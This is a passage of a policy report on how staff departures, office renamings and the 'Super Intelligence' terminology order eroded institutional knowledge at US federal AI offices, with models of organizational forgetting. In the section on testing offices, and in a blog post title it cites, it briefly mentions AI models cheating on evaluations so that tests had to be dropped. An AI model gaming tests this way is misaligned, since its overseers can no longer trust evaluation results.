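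On November 13, 2026, CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, following Trump's order on terminology. The Department of War said programs, solicitations and partnerships would continue, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports a smaller change at several other departments, including Treasury and Homeland Security, which retitled their chief AI officers.

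The Pentagon redesigned the office's website when it renamed the office, and the redesign may do more damage than the new name. CDAO's (2025) organization chart from February 2025 includes a chief technology officer, two deputies and several directors. Vincent (2026) found in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that by late November 2026 the site listed only Stanley and Mapes. The list had been getting shorter since at least May 2025, before the renaming, but companies and military units that rely on the office can no longer look up whom to ask.

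It is unclear who runs even its best-known program, the Maven Smart System. The software, built by the company Palantir, combines intelligence and battlefield data for commanders. An anonymous source told Vincent that Colonel Molly Solsbury, whose appointment as director became public in August, no longer held the job and that several other senior posts were empty. The Pentagon would not confirm who was in charge.

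The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency works on another part of Maven, which it uses to find possible targets in images. Its officials told GAO that the early contracts had no clear requirements, so the agency could not hold companies to their weekly deliverables. Officials wrote stricter terms into later contracts, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that Pentagon policy did not require anyone to record such lessons. A new director can read the stricter terms but may need someone who worked on the early contracts to explain what went wrong without them.

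### The closure of 18F and the end of the Defense Digital Service

The General Services Administration (GSA) founded 18F in 2014 as a team of designers and engineers whom other agencies could hire. Like the AI teams, 18F was young, specialized and dependent on people from the technology industry, though it was not an AI office. It helped build Login.gov, the shared sign-in service for government websites. On March 1, 2025, GSA abolished the unit and locked its staff of fewer than 100 people out of their work accounts. In an open letter, former staff listed the projects they had been working on the day before the closure, including weather data, passport applications and free tax filing.

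18F's closure simultaneously affected all five places where an office keeps its institutional memory. Unlike Melling's team at the UK health department, 18F's staff had no chance to prepare, so agencies had to continue unfinished projects without the people who had designed them. But 18F had worked in public and released much of its code and its guides, so outsiders could keep copies. Some former staff also set up a website under the old name. Agencies could still find 18F's methods and some of its former staff, but no office was responsible for answering their questions.

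The Defense Digital Service lost its staff within weeks of 18F's closure, although nobody dismissed them. Its 14 people had helped build tools for the withdrawal from Afghanistan, for sending aid to Ukraine and for detecting drones. The director, Jennifer Hay, had expected the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting effort, to call on her team for help with automation and AI, and said this was why they had stayed so long (Newsmax, 2025). Twelve of them, including Hay, accepted the administration's deferred resignation offer, and the other two were also leaving, according to SOFX's *Pentagon Defense Digital Service to Shut Down as Entire Staff Resigns* (2025).

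A Pentagon spokesman said CDAO would take over the team's functions. The 2022 merger had already put the Defense Digital Service inside CDAO, so the team's files and tools should have been easy to access. But CDAO inherited the duties without any of the 14 people who knew how to carry them out, and it was losing its own senior staff that same spring.

The White House's US Digital Service kept more of its people but changed its purpose. Barack Obama created it after the failed launch of the government's health insurance website. In Trump's second term it became the home of DOGE under a new name, and a group of its staff resigned rather than help with DOGE's cuts, according to WHYY's *Federal technology staffers resign rather than help Musk and DOGE*.

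### AI and quantum research at the Energy Department

The Energy Department funds research on AI and quantum computing, much of it done at its 17 national laboratories. In *One Year into the Trump Administration*, Wu and Smith (2026) used staff data obtained by the Federation of American Scientists to show that 21 percent of the department's staff left between January 16 and June 6, 2025. Nearly all of those who left, 19 percent of all staff, took deferred resignation. The offices for science and innovation lost 29 percent of their staff, while those for infrastructure lost 55 percent. A new office for clean energy demonstrations lost the most, at 84 percent.

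When the department reorganized in November, after those people had left, it moved its AI and quantum programs from the Office of Science into a new office of their own. The move raised the rank of the AI work, but two months later the department had published little beyond a short announcement and a new organization chart. Career staff still did not know how their reporting lines would change or whether their programs would continue. Wu and Smith give no figures for the AI programs alone, so it is unclear whether the new office began with most of the programs' earlier staff.

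The laboratories probably kept much of the technical knowledge because they have their own scientists. Headquarters lost more of the knowledge needed to direct and pay the laboratories. About half of the department's field lawyers who ran contracts and oversaw the laboratories had left. In September 2025 the department offered up to $50 million for outside lawyers to help with its daily work. Outside lawyers can learn the rules of federal contracting faster than they can learn why a particular laboratory's agreement has an unusual exception.

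Wu and Smith think new hires can't restore the knowledge and working relationships of the people who left. Their organization campaigns for stronger federal science, and the damage they describe is mostly a forecast. The department's need for outside lawyers is firmer evidence.

### NIST's Information Technology Laboratory

The US institute is a small part of NIST and depends on work done by the rest of the agency. At a public meeting in January 2026, Kevin Stine, who directs NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, said that the agency had shed more than 700 positions since Trump took office. His laboratory had lost about 89 people in the past year, almost a quarter of its staff, and had 289 left, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026).

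The laboratory's staff led the work on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023 that many companies and agencies use. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to revise the guide. The staff also test face recognition software, classify attacks on machine-learning systems, and help draft international AI standards. Until its duties were rewritten in 2026, the US institute was supposed to develop voluntary standards with the laboratory. The laboratory also produced the security catalog that CDAO's officials misread.

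Stine said that emerging technologies and the administration's priorities would still come first and would get enough resources. AI is both, so more of the losses were probably in other subjects. There is no public breakdown of how many of the 89 worked on AI or where they went.

The effect on encryption is better documented. The laboratory checks that commercial products encrypt data properly before the government buys them. Junior staff used to do much of this work by reading hundreds of pages of technical documents. The 30 most recent checks had taken an average of 348 days. David Hawes, who manages the program, said that the backlog had fallen from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, "in spite of the loss". Better methods had more than made up for the missing staff, though he thought the backlog would be shorter if they had stayed. NIST hopes to automate more of the work, which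 would help with the backlog. But junior staff also learned the field by reading those documents, so the laboratory will need another way to train them.

The Partnership for Public Service found in *The Unraveling of Public Science* that NIST's spending on outside research contracts more than doubled between fiscal 2024 and 2025. Some of this money may pay contractors for work employees used to do, but the figure does not show what NIST bought.

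### Who replaced the people who left?

Between December 2024 and the end of 2025, 10,109 employees with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health left the federal government. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that promotes a stronger civil service, cites this figure from the journal Science. The largest groups worked at health agencies, so only a small share can have been AI specialists. The National Science Foundation and the Energy Department, which both fund AI research, were among the three agencies that lost the largest shares of their staff with doctorates.

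Across all occupations, 22 large agencies hired about one new employee for every three who left in 2025. DefenseScoop's *Watchdog review sheds new light on DOGE's downsizing impacts at DOD* reports GAO's count of about 378,000 departures and 127,000 hires. The Pentagon's civilian staff fell by 82,940, or 10.7 percent. In Government Executive's *Weakening career staff while boosting political appointees at science agencies*, Brandon Lardy of the Partnership predicted that some of the losses would take years or even generations to repair.

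The way people left also limited what they could pass on. About 129,000 people took deferred resignation in 2025. GAO's Dawn Locke told DefenseScoop that they usually spent five to nine months on leave with full pay and benefits, doing no work. The government could have used part of that time for handovers, but it left the remaining staff to work out the job on their own.

Michael said in December 2025 that he was trying to rebuild CDAO's talent but found it "really hard" because AI experts could earn much more in private industry. The new leaders knew the government, but had spent most of their publicly known careers in other offices. They could bring new skills and contacts, but not knowledge of why CDAO made the decisions it did in 2022.

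The Energy Department is a rare case of an agency keeping the knowledge it was about to lose. During the government shutdown of October 2025, it sent layoff notices that affected an estimated 187 people. The law that ended the shutdown in November canceled the notices, so the same people could return to their work.

New employees at other agencies often have few records to learn from. GAO studied 13 AI purchases at the Pentagon, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and GSA, and found that none of the four agencies systematically recorded what it had learned. Veterans Affairs dropped a tool for detecting suicide risk in January 2023 because it was not enough of an improvement to justify the cost. The department did not record the lessons, although it had several other AI projects on suicide prevention. GSA did better with USAi, its chatbot service for federal agencies, by reusing contract terms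 that had worked before. Officials at every agency GAO spoke to said they had to work out for themselves how to buy AI. All four agencies agreed to start collecting lessons, and Homeland Security planned to add this to its guidance by July 2026.

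## What happens to written records when offices are renamed or presidents leave?

GAO's study of AI purchases dealt with lessons that nobody had written down. When officials do keep written records, one of two federal laws determines who has them after the officials leave.

### Agency files stay with the agency

The Federal Records Act requires ordinary departments and agencies to document their organization, decisions and procedures. Their records include emails, databases and web pages as well as paper. An agency can destroy a record only on a schedule that the National Archives has approved. It sends the small share with lasting value to the Archives, often decades later, and until then the files stay with the people doing the work. If that work moves to another agency, the files normally go with it.

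The US institute's files belong to NIST, so the institute's name changes did not affect the files' legal status. An engineer who joins in December 2026 can use what her predecessors wrote in 2024 if she knows it exists and has the right clearance, and if the companies' confidentiality terms allow it.

Much of the detail will not last, though. Many agencies follow a schedule under which they keep senior officials' email permanently but can delete most other employees' email after seven years. If NIST follows this schedule, it could start deleting the institute's earliest email in late 2030. It would keep the directors' email, but the explanation for an odd test result is more likely to be in an email between engineers.

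### A president's files go to the National Archives

Congress passed the Presidential Records Act in 1978, after Richard Nixon tried to keep control of his papers. The act made the official records of every president from Ronald Reagan onward government property. It covers the president, his personal staff and the parts of the Executive Office that exist mainly to advise him. Custody passes to the National Archives when he leaves office. The public can request the records after five years, but he can keep some kinds closed for up to 12. For Biden's records, those periods end in January 2030 and January 2037.

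A new president's staff do not have to wait that long, because the sitting president can obtain a predecessor's records if his office needs the information for current business and cannot get it elsewhere. The former president can object that the information is privileged. Knowing what to request is harder. An adviser who has never heard that an earlier team considered and rejected a testing rule will not ask for the memo that explains why.

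| Office | Law | What a newcomer can read on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| US institute, as part of NIST | Federal Records Act | The office's files since 2023, within the limits of clearance and confidentiality |
| OSTP | Federal Records Act for the office, Presidential Records Act for the director's work as a presidential adviser | The office's files from earlier administrations, but not the last director's papers as a presidential adviser |
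| National Security Council | Presidential Records Act | Published documents, copies that agencies hold, and any notes the outgoing team left |
| Personal advisers, such as the AI czar | Presidential Records Act | The same as at the National Security Council |

OSTP is in the Executive Office, but it has legal duties of its own and counts as an agency. In 2016 a federal appeals court treated it as one in a dispute over emails in a private account used by John Holdren, its director under Obama. The court held that an agency cannot put its records out of reach by leaving them in its director's private email. In 1996 the same court had ruled that the National Security Council was not an agency, because it works so closely with the president and has little authority of its own.

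Staff turnover at OSTP therefore damages its files less than its unwritten knowledge. When Kratsios's team arrived in 2025, it could in principle have read how Biden's OSTP drafted the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, but hardly any of the drafters were still there to explain it.

Kratsios comes under both laws because he is OSTP's director and also assistant to the president for science and technology. This could affect the records of the three senior officials who were due to move from the US institute to the White House. What they write for him as OSTP's director should stay in the office, but what they write for him as the president's assistant will go to the Archives when Trump leaves in January 2029. NIST would still have the test results, but the next administration could have trouble finding out how the president's advisers interpreted them.

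Copies reduce the damage, because an agency that receives a document from the White House normally keeps it as its own record. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the institute set up its TRAINS taskforce in November 2024 partly to carry out Biden's national security memorandum on AI. NIST should still have the memorandum, but it is much less likely to have the National Security Council's drafts or a record of who objected to them.

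### What the "Super Intelligence" order covers

Neither law ensures that people can find the records an agency has kept. They usually use a search term, and in September 2026 Trump changed the most important term.

According to Hendrix's *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (2026), Trump told the United Nations on September 22 that "all United States documents and hopefully the world's will be changed" to the new term, "super intelligence". A State Department official then instructed diplomats to replace every reference to artificial intelligence "in our documents and positions". ABC News reported in *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026) that the instruction went to the bureau that deals with international organizations.

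The executive order that Trump signed a week later, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), does less than he promised in his speech. Agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other documents that are not laws, as far as the law permits. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, the order applies to future documents. Existing regulations, presidential actions, contracts, grants and technical documents keep their wording unless someone amends them later. An ANI news agency report on webindia123, *Inaugurating the era of Super Intelligence* (2026), also lists historical archival records among the exceptions.

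Laws keep their titles too, because only Congress can change them. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 still has that name, and the order uses the act's definition of AI to define "Super Intelligence." Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days, until November 28, to propose a new legal definition and matching changes to existing laws. It is unclear whether he met the deadline. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has predicted that from next year Congress will not use "SI" for ordinary AI.

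It is less clear how the order applies to datasets, because none of these summaries mentions them. A dataset published before the order is probably exempt as a technical document, but the web page describing it is part of a website, which agencies are supposed to update. A report's publication date shows whether it is older than the order, but staff revise web pages for years, and the order's exceptions do not clearly protect the older text on them.

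Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, written for an association of privacy professionals, notes that existing documents "do not need to be rewritten", which is not a ban on rewriting them. The order also includes a promise that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting. A records officer can hardly index seven decades of files on artificial intelligence without acknowledging the term. The exception for archival records therefore presumably covers the index, though a cautious official might still leave the old term out.

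### What agencies have altered so far

NIST renamed its main page on the subject within a day. It created the page on June 2, 2017, and last changed it on the afternoon of September 30, 2026. The page is now titled *Super intelligence*, so anyone who relies on the creation date, as search tools often do, could wrongly conclude that NIST was writing about super intelligence during Trump's first year in office. The page still links to the AI Risk Management Framework under that name, and to a list of legal mandates whose web address contains "artificial-intelligence".

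The National Institutes of Health (NIH) handled its wording more carefully. Its October notice to grant applicants, *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), quotes the legal definition of AI with "[Super]" in place of "Artificial". A footnote cites the law, so readers can see what NIH changed and find the original. Questions go to the Office of the Chief Super Intelligence Officer.

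Using internal documents and meeting recordings, Dinner (2026) reported in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* that the order was changing NASA's communications and digital systems. Senior officials wanted the changes made faster, and some employees were worried. Digital systems are a bigger concern than press releases because software often finds files by their labels and may stop finding them if someone changes a label in one place but not another.

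Elsewhere, agencies use both terms. Giella found that a State Department page describes an international supply chain agreement as the department's flagship effort on "Super Intelligence", then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards to advance super intelligence in science, but half of the 12 projects it listed for its Office of Science have "AI" in their names. One of them, AI-extended Interfacial Separations, is known as AXIS, so replacing "AI" would break the acronym.

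The White House had not finished its own changes either. A copy of its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order has menu entries reading "Lead the World in AI" and "AI.Gov". The web page for the order itself has the wrong hidden description, which search engines can use to summarize a page. The description is the text of a November 2025 proclamation about National Adoption Month. The order is preserved in full on an official site, but an automated index that relied on that description would misclassify it as a document about adoption.

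None of this destroys information, but anyone researching federal AI policy now has to search for both the old and new terms, and the new ones are poor search terms. Technologists already used "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that surpass human abilities, so a search for it brings up old debates about the distant future along with this year's purchasing guidance. "SI" is worse, particularly at NIST, where it has long stood for the International System of Units, the modern metric system, so searching the agency's files for "SI standards" will return a lot of material on metric units.

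A search for the old term can miss new work. The center's October guidance on incidents has "Super Intelligence Training" in its title, so a company looking for federal advice on AI incidents might never find it. California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it, so state and federal officials will file documents about the same systems under different names.

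### Three names on one web page

Name changes have accumulated on the US institute's home page. The address still contains "aisi", from the 2023 name, while the heading uses the 2026 name, CAISSI, and a news item lower down uses the 2025 name, CAISI. The center's duties now refer to "SI systems", but the research blog on the same page has a post about cheating on "AI Agent Evaluations". NIST's text also lists the Department of Defense as a partner, more than a year after the administration started calling it the Department of War, so whoever revised the list seems to have replaced only one term.

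The outdated address is useful because a link in a 2024 article still works. But NIST gave its main AI page a new address to match the page's new title, so older links to that page work only if NIST redirects them.

A working link can also mislead. Someone who follows a 2024 citation about the institute's work on individual rights will reach a page that does not mention those rights. The description of the center gives no earlier names and no date for its current wording, so the reader cannot tell whether the citation was wrong or the page has changed. The 2025 and 2026 versions of the center's duties can be compared only because SSTI, an outside organization, reproduced the 2025 version when it appeared.

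NIST handled the 2024 announcement of the TRAINS taskforce better. The original text is still online, with its old names and a quotation from Biden's commerce secretary. In May 2026 staff added a note that the institute had become CAISI and that the taskforce had grown to include more than ten agencies, and they put the date of the update at the bottom. The page has since gone out of date, because the center and the Pentagon's AI office, a founding member, both have new names again, but a newcomer could still use it to work out who did what.

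Readers can still trace the institute's other early work through NIST's list of AI news, whose known gaps are in newer material. So the public does not seem to have lost the institute's early publications because of the renamings, and the halt in new model assessments is a much bigger loss.

### What happened to documents produced under Biden's AI order

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023, led to many memos, guidance documents and reports. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office and three days later signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The new order required his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the old one and identify whatever conflicted with the new policy. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as the law allowed. The White House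 budget office had 60 days to revise two memos, on how agencies use AI and how they buy it.

All of this concerned whether the documents still applied. Trump did not tell anyone to delete them, and those that did not conflict with the new policy could stay in force. A reader may be wrong to assume that the government suppressed a document because its link is dead, or that agencies still follow it because the link works.

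| What happened | Example | Can outsiders read it? | Does it still apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted from a website | The Commerce Department's description of its testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft | Only in copies that others made | Unclear; removing the page did not cancel the agreements |
| Withdrawn | The budget office's two 2024 memos on AI | Yes, in the archived copy of Biden's website | No; new memos replaced them in April 2025 |
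| Moved | *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* | Yes, at a National Archives address | It was never binding |
| Online but out of force | Executive Order 14110 | Yes | No |
| Rewritten in place | The US institute's list of duties | Only the current wording | Yes, as rewritten |

The Federal Records Act requires the Commerce Department to keep its agreements with the companies even after deleting the web page that described them, so a new CAISI employee should still be able to read them. The public and Congress lost their access, which is why Khanna had to ask about the deletion in a letter.

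The memos that replaced the two withdrawn ones still require each agency to have a chief AI officer and publish a yearly inventory of its AI systems. An official who reads only the new memos will know the current rules but may not realize that some are older than the administration, or that her agency has already spent a year working out how to follow them.

The revoked order is easy to find. The Federal Register (2023) has the full text on a government website, because the government does not remove orders from the Register when a president revokes them. The text has no notice that the order is out of force, so readers have to learn that elsewhere. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies that Georgetown University researchers built, has a copy outside government, titled *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

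In the copy of the US Code (the official collection of federal laws) on the legal research site CounselStack, the notes to the 2020 AI law briefly summarize Biden's order and print its replacement in full. This suits a lawyer who needs the current rules, but a historian, or an official wondering where an odd requirement came from, would have to follow the citation back to the Federal Register for the full text of Biden's order.

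### How far web archives can fill the gaps

Each new president starts with an almost empty White House website. The National Archives keeps a frozen copy of the old site at a different address, and most of the AI documents from Biden's White House are now there. Links to their original addresses generally fail, including those in academic papers and in agencies' own guidance. Anyone who knows the documents' titles can find them with a short search.

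Agency websites do not get the same treatment, because the agencies continue to operate. Since 2008, a group of libraries and nonprofits, including the Internet Archive, has copied federal websites around the end of each presidential term. The most recent collection covers the handover from Biden to Trump and should show the US institute's pages under its original name. But the institute changed its name in June 2025 and again in the autumn of 2026, both in the middle of a term. For those changes, researchers depend on the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which saves pages at irregular intervals.

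Two saved copies of a page can prove that its wording changed between two dates, but not who ordered the change or why. If the copies are months apart, they may not even show whether the change came before or after an executive order. Web archives often miss material that a visitor has to search for, such as the contents of a database, and they never had the internal files. A missing copy does not prove that a page never existed, since the archiving software may not have visited it.

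## Which knowledge leaves with the staff, and how quickly?

If a new engineer at the US institute could read every file her predecessors left and knew what names the files were under, she could probably repeat one of their old tests. Testing a new model would be harder, because the files hold only part of what her predecessors knew, and she might have nobody to ask about the rest.

### What an AI testing office knows

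The skill a testing office uses most is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. The same model can do well or badly depending on how testers word a task, which tools they provide, and how many attempts and how much computing power they allow. Testers save most of these choices in software, so a successor can rerun last year's test without much help. But when a new model scores badly, the successor has to decide whether the model can't do the task or the setup is holding it back. An experienced colleague might spot the problem within minutes, for example by noticing that the model keeps stopping one step too early, but could not have listed every such sign in advance.

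An office also learns from tests that failed. It may have dropped a test because models found a way to cheat, because a software fault made some tasks impossible, or because the answers were already online when companies trained their models. Staff who are busy building a replacement may never write down the reason, even if it would take only a paragraph. The old scores remain in the software without the reasons for distrusting them, so a successor could revive a bad test and believe its results.

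A threshold is the test result at which an office treats a model as dangerous enough to act on. It might match human experts' scores, or it might be a compromise between two agencies. A successor who doesn't know the reason for the number can't tell whether to raise it when the test changes. A memo can preserve nearly all of this reasoning if someone writes it when the threshold is set and includes the options the office rejected.

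Access to companies' models depends partly on legal agreements, which stay on file when staff leave. Day to day, it also depends on accounts, keys and special versions of a model with some safeguards switched off. These can stop working without warning, and someone then has to know who at the company can fix them and what the company has refused before. A list of contacts goes out of date quickly because people at the companies change jobs too, and those still listed may not talk frankly to a stranger.

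| What the office knows | What a document can carry | What software can carry | What only a colleague can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to get a model to show its full ability | Standard settings, known mistakes | The testing program, its tools and saved settings | The judgment of whether a low score is real |
| Which tests failed and why | Nearly all of it | Old scores and transcripts | Doubts that nobody thought worth recording |
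| The reasons behind a threshold | Nearly all of it | The number itself | Compromises that nobody wanted on paper |
| How each company's access works | The agreement and the official procedure | Accounts and keys, until they expire | What to do when the procedure fails |
| Whom to call | Names and roles, until they change | A shared contact list | An introduction to someone who trusts her |

Much of what leaves with a tester is therefore knowledge she could have written down. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, point out that when records are poor, the remaining staff have nothing to refresh their memories with and new staff have nothing to learn from.

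Software preserves more knowledge than a document does, but someone still has to know how to run it. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, an essay that draws on the work of the physicist César Hidalgo, retells the story of Moses Brown, who was trying to spin cotton by machine in New England. Brown had acquired a machine built by two Scotsmen who had seen the British original, but it was flawed and he did not know how to operate it. He had to wait for Samuel Slater, who had worked with the machines in Britain, to come and fix it. A new team that inherits a testing program could be in much the same position.

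### How many people need to know a thing?

The simplest way to estimate how fast an office loses knowledge that only its staff hold is to calculate what share of them remain. If a fraction r of the staff leaves each year, and everyone is equally likely to go, then (1 − r)ᵗ of the original staff remain after t years. If 30 percent leave each year, about 34 percent of the original staff remain after three years (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343).

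If each employee has a 0.66 probability of leaving within three years, the office has the same probability of losing a fact that only one of them knows. The probability falls to 0.43 if two people know the fact, because both must leave, and to 0.28 if three do. An office with 100 facts, each known to two people, should expect to lose about 43 of them in three years.

| Yearly turnover | Original staff left after three years | Chance of losing what one person knew | What two people knew | What three people knew |
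|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 73% | 27% | 7% | 2% |
| 30 percent | 34% | 66% | 43% | 28% |
| 50 percent | 13% | 88% | 77% | 67% |

Neither institute publishes its turnover, so these rates are only illustrations. Having a second person who knows something helps most in an office that few people leave. It cuts the risk of losing that knowledge by almost three-quarters at 10 percent annual turnover, but by only an eighth at 50 percent. If 30 percent leave each year, eight people would have to know the same thing to bring the risk below 5 percent. An office as small as the US institute can hardly have eight people who understand each test.

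### When people leave together

Multiplying each person's probability of leaving is valid only if the departures are independent, and the most damaging ones usually aren't. A budget cut, a rule about who is easiest to dismiss or a job offer to a whole team can remove everyone who knows a particular thing in the same month.

Suppose that everyone who knows a fact joined within the past year, and that there is a one-in-five chance of a cut that dismisses all recent hires. If c is the chance of the cut, p the chance that any one person leaves for ordinary reasons, and n the number of people who know the fact, then the chance of losing it is c + (1 − c)pⁿ. With three people, and p still at 0.66, the possible cut raises the risk from 28 percent to 43 percent. With ten people the risk is 21 percent, and adding more recent hires can't bring it below 20 percent, because a cut would dismiss them all.

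The US institute was in this position in early 2025. It had done most of its hiring within the past year, and NIST was preparing to dismiss probationary employees. Sharing knowledge among people hired together protects it against resignations but not against a cut like that. Sharing it with a longer-serving colleague is safer. In the same example, the risk of loss is 55 percent with two recent hires and 48 percent with one recent hire and one veteran who is exempt from the cut. The Defense Digital Service is the extreme case. Its 14 people decided to leave at nearly the same time, so knowledge they all shared was about as exposed as knowledge only one of them had.

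Knowledge is more likely to survive when more people each have all of it, but the lessons Broekema describes, which a team holds jointly, are easier to lose when they depend on more people. If a test works only when two particular people run it together, the chance that both are still there after three years is 0.34 × 0.34, or 12 percent. If it takes three people, the chance is 4 percent.

Departure rates also differ within an office. Suppose half the staff are testers whom AI companies want to hire. Half of the remaining testers leave each year, compared with 10 percent of the other staff. The office loses 30 percent of its staff in the first year, as before. After three years it still has 43 percent of its original staff, more than the simple model predicts, but only one in eight of its original testers. The headcount for the whole office would therefore greatly understate the loss of testing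 expertise.

The model also leaves out teaching and forgetting. If a tester explains the reasons for a threshold to a newcomer before leaving, the office retains that knowledge. A tester who stays may forget the reasons.

### How fast did the shipyards forget?

Economists have studied forgetting mostly in manufacturing, where output per hour gives them something to measure. Their basic model tracks experience instead of people:

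Kₜ = λKₜ₋₁ + qₜ

Here Kₜ is the organization's stock of useful experience at the end of month t, and Kₜ₋₁ is the stock one month earlier. qₜ is the experience gained during the month, which researchers count in units such as ships built. λ (lambda) is the share of the old stock that survives the month. If λ is 1, the organization forgets nothing. If λ is 0.95, it loses 5 percent a month, and a shipyard that stops building keeps λ¹², or about 54 percent, of its experience after a year.

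Forgetting also limits how much an organization can know while it is still working. A yard that builds ten ships a month will eventually lose as much experience each month as it gains. If it retains 95% of its experience from month to month (λ = 0.95), it levels off at 200 ships' worth; at 75% (λ = 0.75), it levels off at only 40. By the same logic, a testing office that can afford only half as many tests will gradually fall to half the experience, even if nobody leaves.

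Researchers cannot observe K, so they look for the value of λ at which the calculated stock best explains how much labor each product took. The best-known case is the Liberty ship, a cargo ship that American yards mass-produced during the Second World War. The yards opened at different times, so on any date some had much more experience than others with the same design. This helps researchers separate what a yard had learned from improvements in technology that reached every yard at once.

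Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple concluded in 1990 that the Liberty shipyards' knowledge faded by about 15 to 25 percent a month, according to a passage from Hidalgo's 2025 book *The Infinite Alphabet* in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. Thompson (2007) studied the yards again in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, using new data from the National Archives. Hidalgo gives Thompson's rate as 3 to 6 percent a month, but Thompson concludes in the paper's abstract that the rates are much smaller than earlier estimates and "may well be zero".

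| Estimate for the Liberty ship yards | Lost each month | Left after a year without production | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple, upper end | 25% | 3% | 2.4 months |
| Argote, Beckman and Epple, lower end | 15% | 14% | 4.3 months |
| Thompson, upper end as Hidalgo gives it | 6% | 48% | 11 months |
| Thompson, lower end as Hidalgo gives it | 3% | 69% | 23 months |
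| Thompson, if the rate is zero | 0% | 100% | Never |

Between them, two studies of the same shipyards allow for a yard losing nearly all its knowledge in a year or none of it. The results differ partly because Thompson could account for what each yard was building. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar ship slows down for a while, and if the data don't record the switch, the slowdown looks like forgetting.

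Lanier Benkard's influential 2000 study of aircraft production at Lockheed estimated that the company kept 61 percent of its experience over a year. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes a challenge from Nickelsburg and Pilarski, two economists who had worked on the costs of the MD-80 airliner at McDonnell Douglas. They had seen what happens on an assembly line when production slows, and they asked whether costs rise because workers forget or because of other disruptions. They found much less forgetting once they included factors that earlier work had left out.

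An AI testing office is more like an engineering consultancy than a shipyard, because its staff work on a series of different projects. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* used seven years of project data from an architectural engineering firm and found virtually no loss of knowledge. It also found that the firm learned faster as it gained experience. These results are encouraging for an office whose staff mostly stay, but they come from only one firm, and we can infer little from them about an office that loses a whole team in a month.

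### Do people forget, or do they leave?

In the basic model, λ doesn't show whether a company's experience faded because workers got rusty or because they left, and that difference matters for government offices. Most earlier studies, including Thompson's, had no records of individual workers, so they had to treat the experience of people who had left as if it were still as useful as everyone else's.

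David and Brachet were able to separate the two using records of every trauma-related ambulance run in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005, which let them link each emergency to individual paramedics. In their version of the model, λ applies only to people who stay. A second number, γ (gamma), is the share of a leaver's experience that the company keeps from one period to the next. If γ is as high as λ, the company loses nothing extra when someone leaves, and if γ is zero, it loses all of her experience. A third number, μ (mu), is what a newcomer's recent experience is worth compared with an established employee's.

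Suppose that people who stay forget 10 percent of their experience each year, that a company loses 30 percent of what a leaver knew, and that newcomers are as useful as anyone else. The leaver would have forgotten 10 percent anyway, so her departure accounts for the other 20 percent. David and Brachet found about the same ratio at ambulance companies, where turnover accounted for about two-thirds of the lost experience and the decay of paramedics' skills for the rest.

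The ratio may not carry over to an AI office. A testing office can give its hardest work to its most experienced people, but an ambulance company sends whichever crew is closest, so its routines can do less to make up for a weak crew. David and Brachet also expect turnover to matter less where technology changes quickly, because the leavers' experience was already losing value, and AI changes much faster than emergency medicine. But they expect both kinds of loss to be worse if the office never recorded its experience.

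For a government office, γ is the most useful number because it depends partly on what happens after someone leaves. It was above zero for Kathy Melling's old team because she kept answering their emails. It should also be well above zero for the Pentagon's former technology chief, who returned to a laboratory that works for the department. For someone who joins an AI company, it may be close to zero, at least on subjects where the office and the company have different interests.

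### What would go first?

Nobody seems to have estimated λ or γ for an AI office, so how quickly it would lose each item in the inventory is a matter of judgment. Contacts probably go first. If a tester doesn't introduce her colleagues to her contacts before she leaves, it is hard to do so later, and the office notices only when it next needs a favor. Access to a company's models may last longer, since the accounts keep working until they expire, even after the person who arranged them has left.

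Even people who stay can lose their skill at testing if the office stops running tests. David and Brachet cite earlier research showing that people lose speed sooner than accuracy, and that skills decay most in tasks with a fixed sequence of steps. If that holds for evaluators, those who haven't run the standard tests for a year would become slow at them before they started making mistakes. Their judgment about odd results might last longer, because it doesn't depend on remembering a sequence.

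The reasons behind a policy threshold remain available as long as one of the people who drafted it is still in the office. When the last drafter leaves, the office loses them all at once. Staff may not notice for years, because the threshold is still in the policy and they go on applying it.

Some evidence suggests that knowledge lasts longer in tools. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* (2015) examined 2,732 quality improvement efforts at 295 suppliers of a car manufacturer and found that suppliers lost less when the knowledge was in technology than when it was in routines or people. Each year they lost more than 16 percent of their gains from practice alone and 13 percent of those from deliberate improvement projects. These losses are much slower than in the early Liberty ship estimates, where a similar percentage was lost in a single month.

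An AI office's testing software should probably outlast its testers' memories. Unlike factory equipment, though, the software becomes less useful when a company withdraws an old model that the office needs for comparison.

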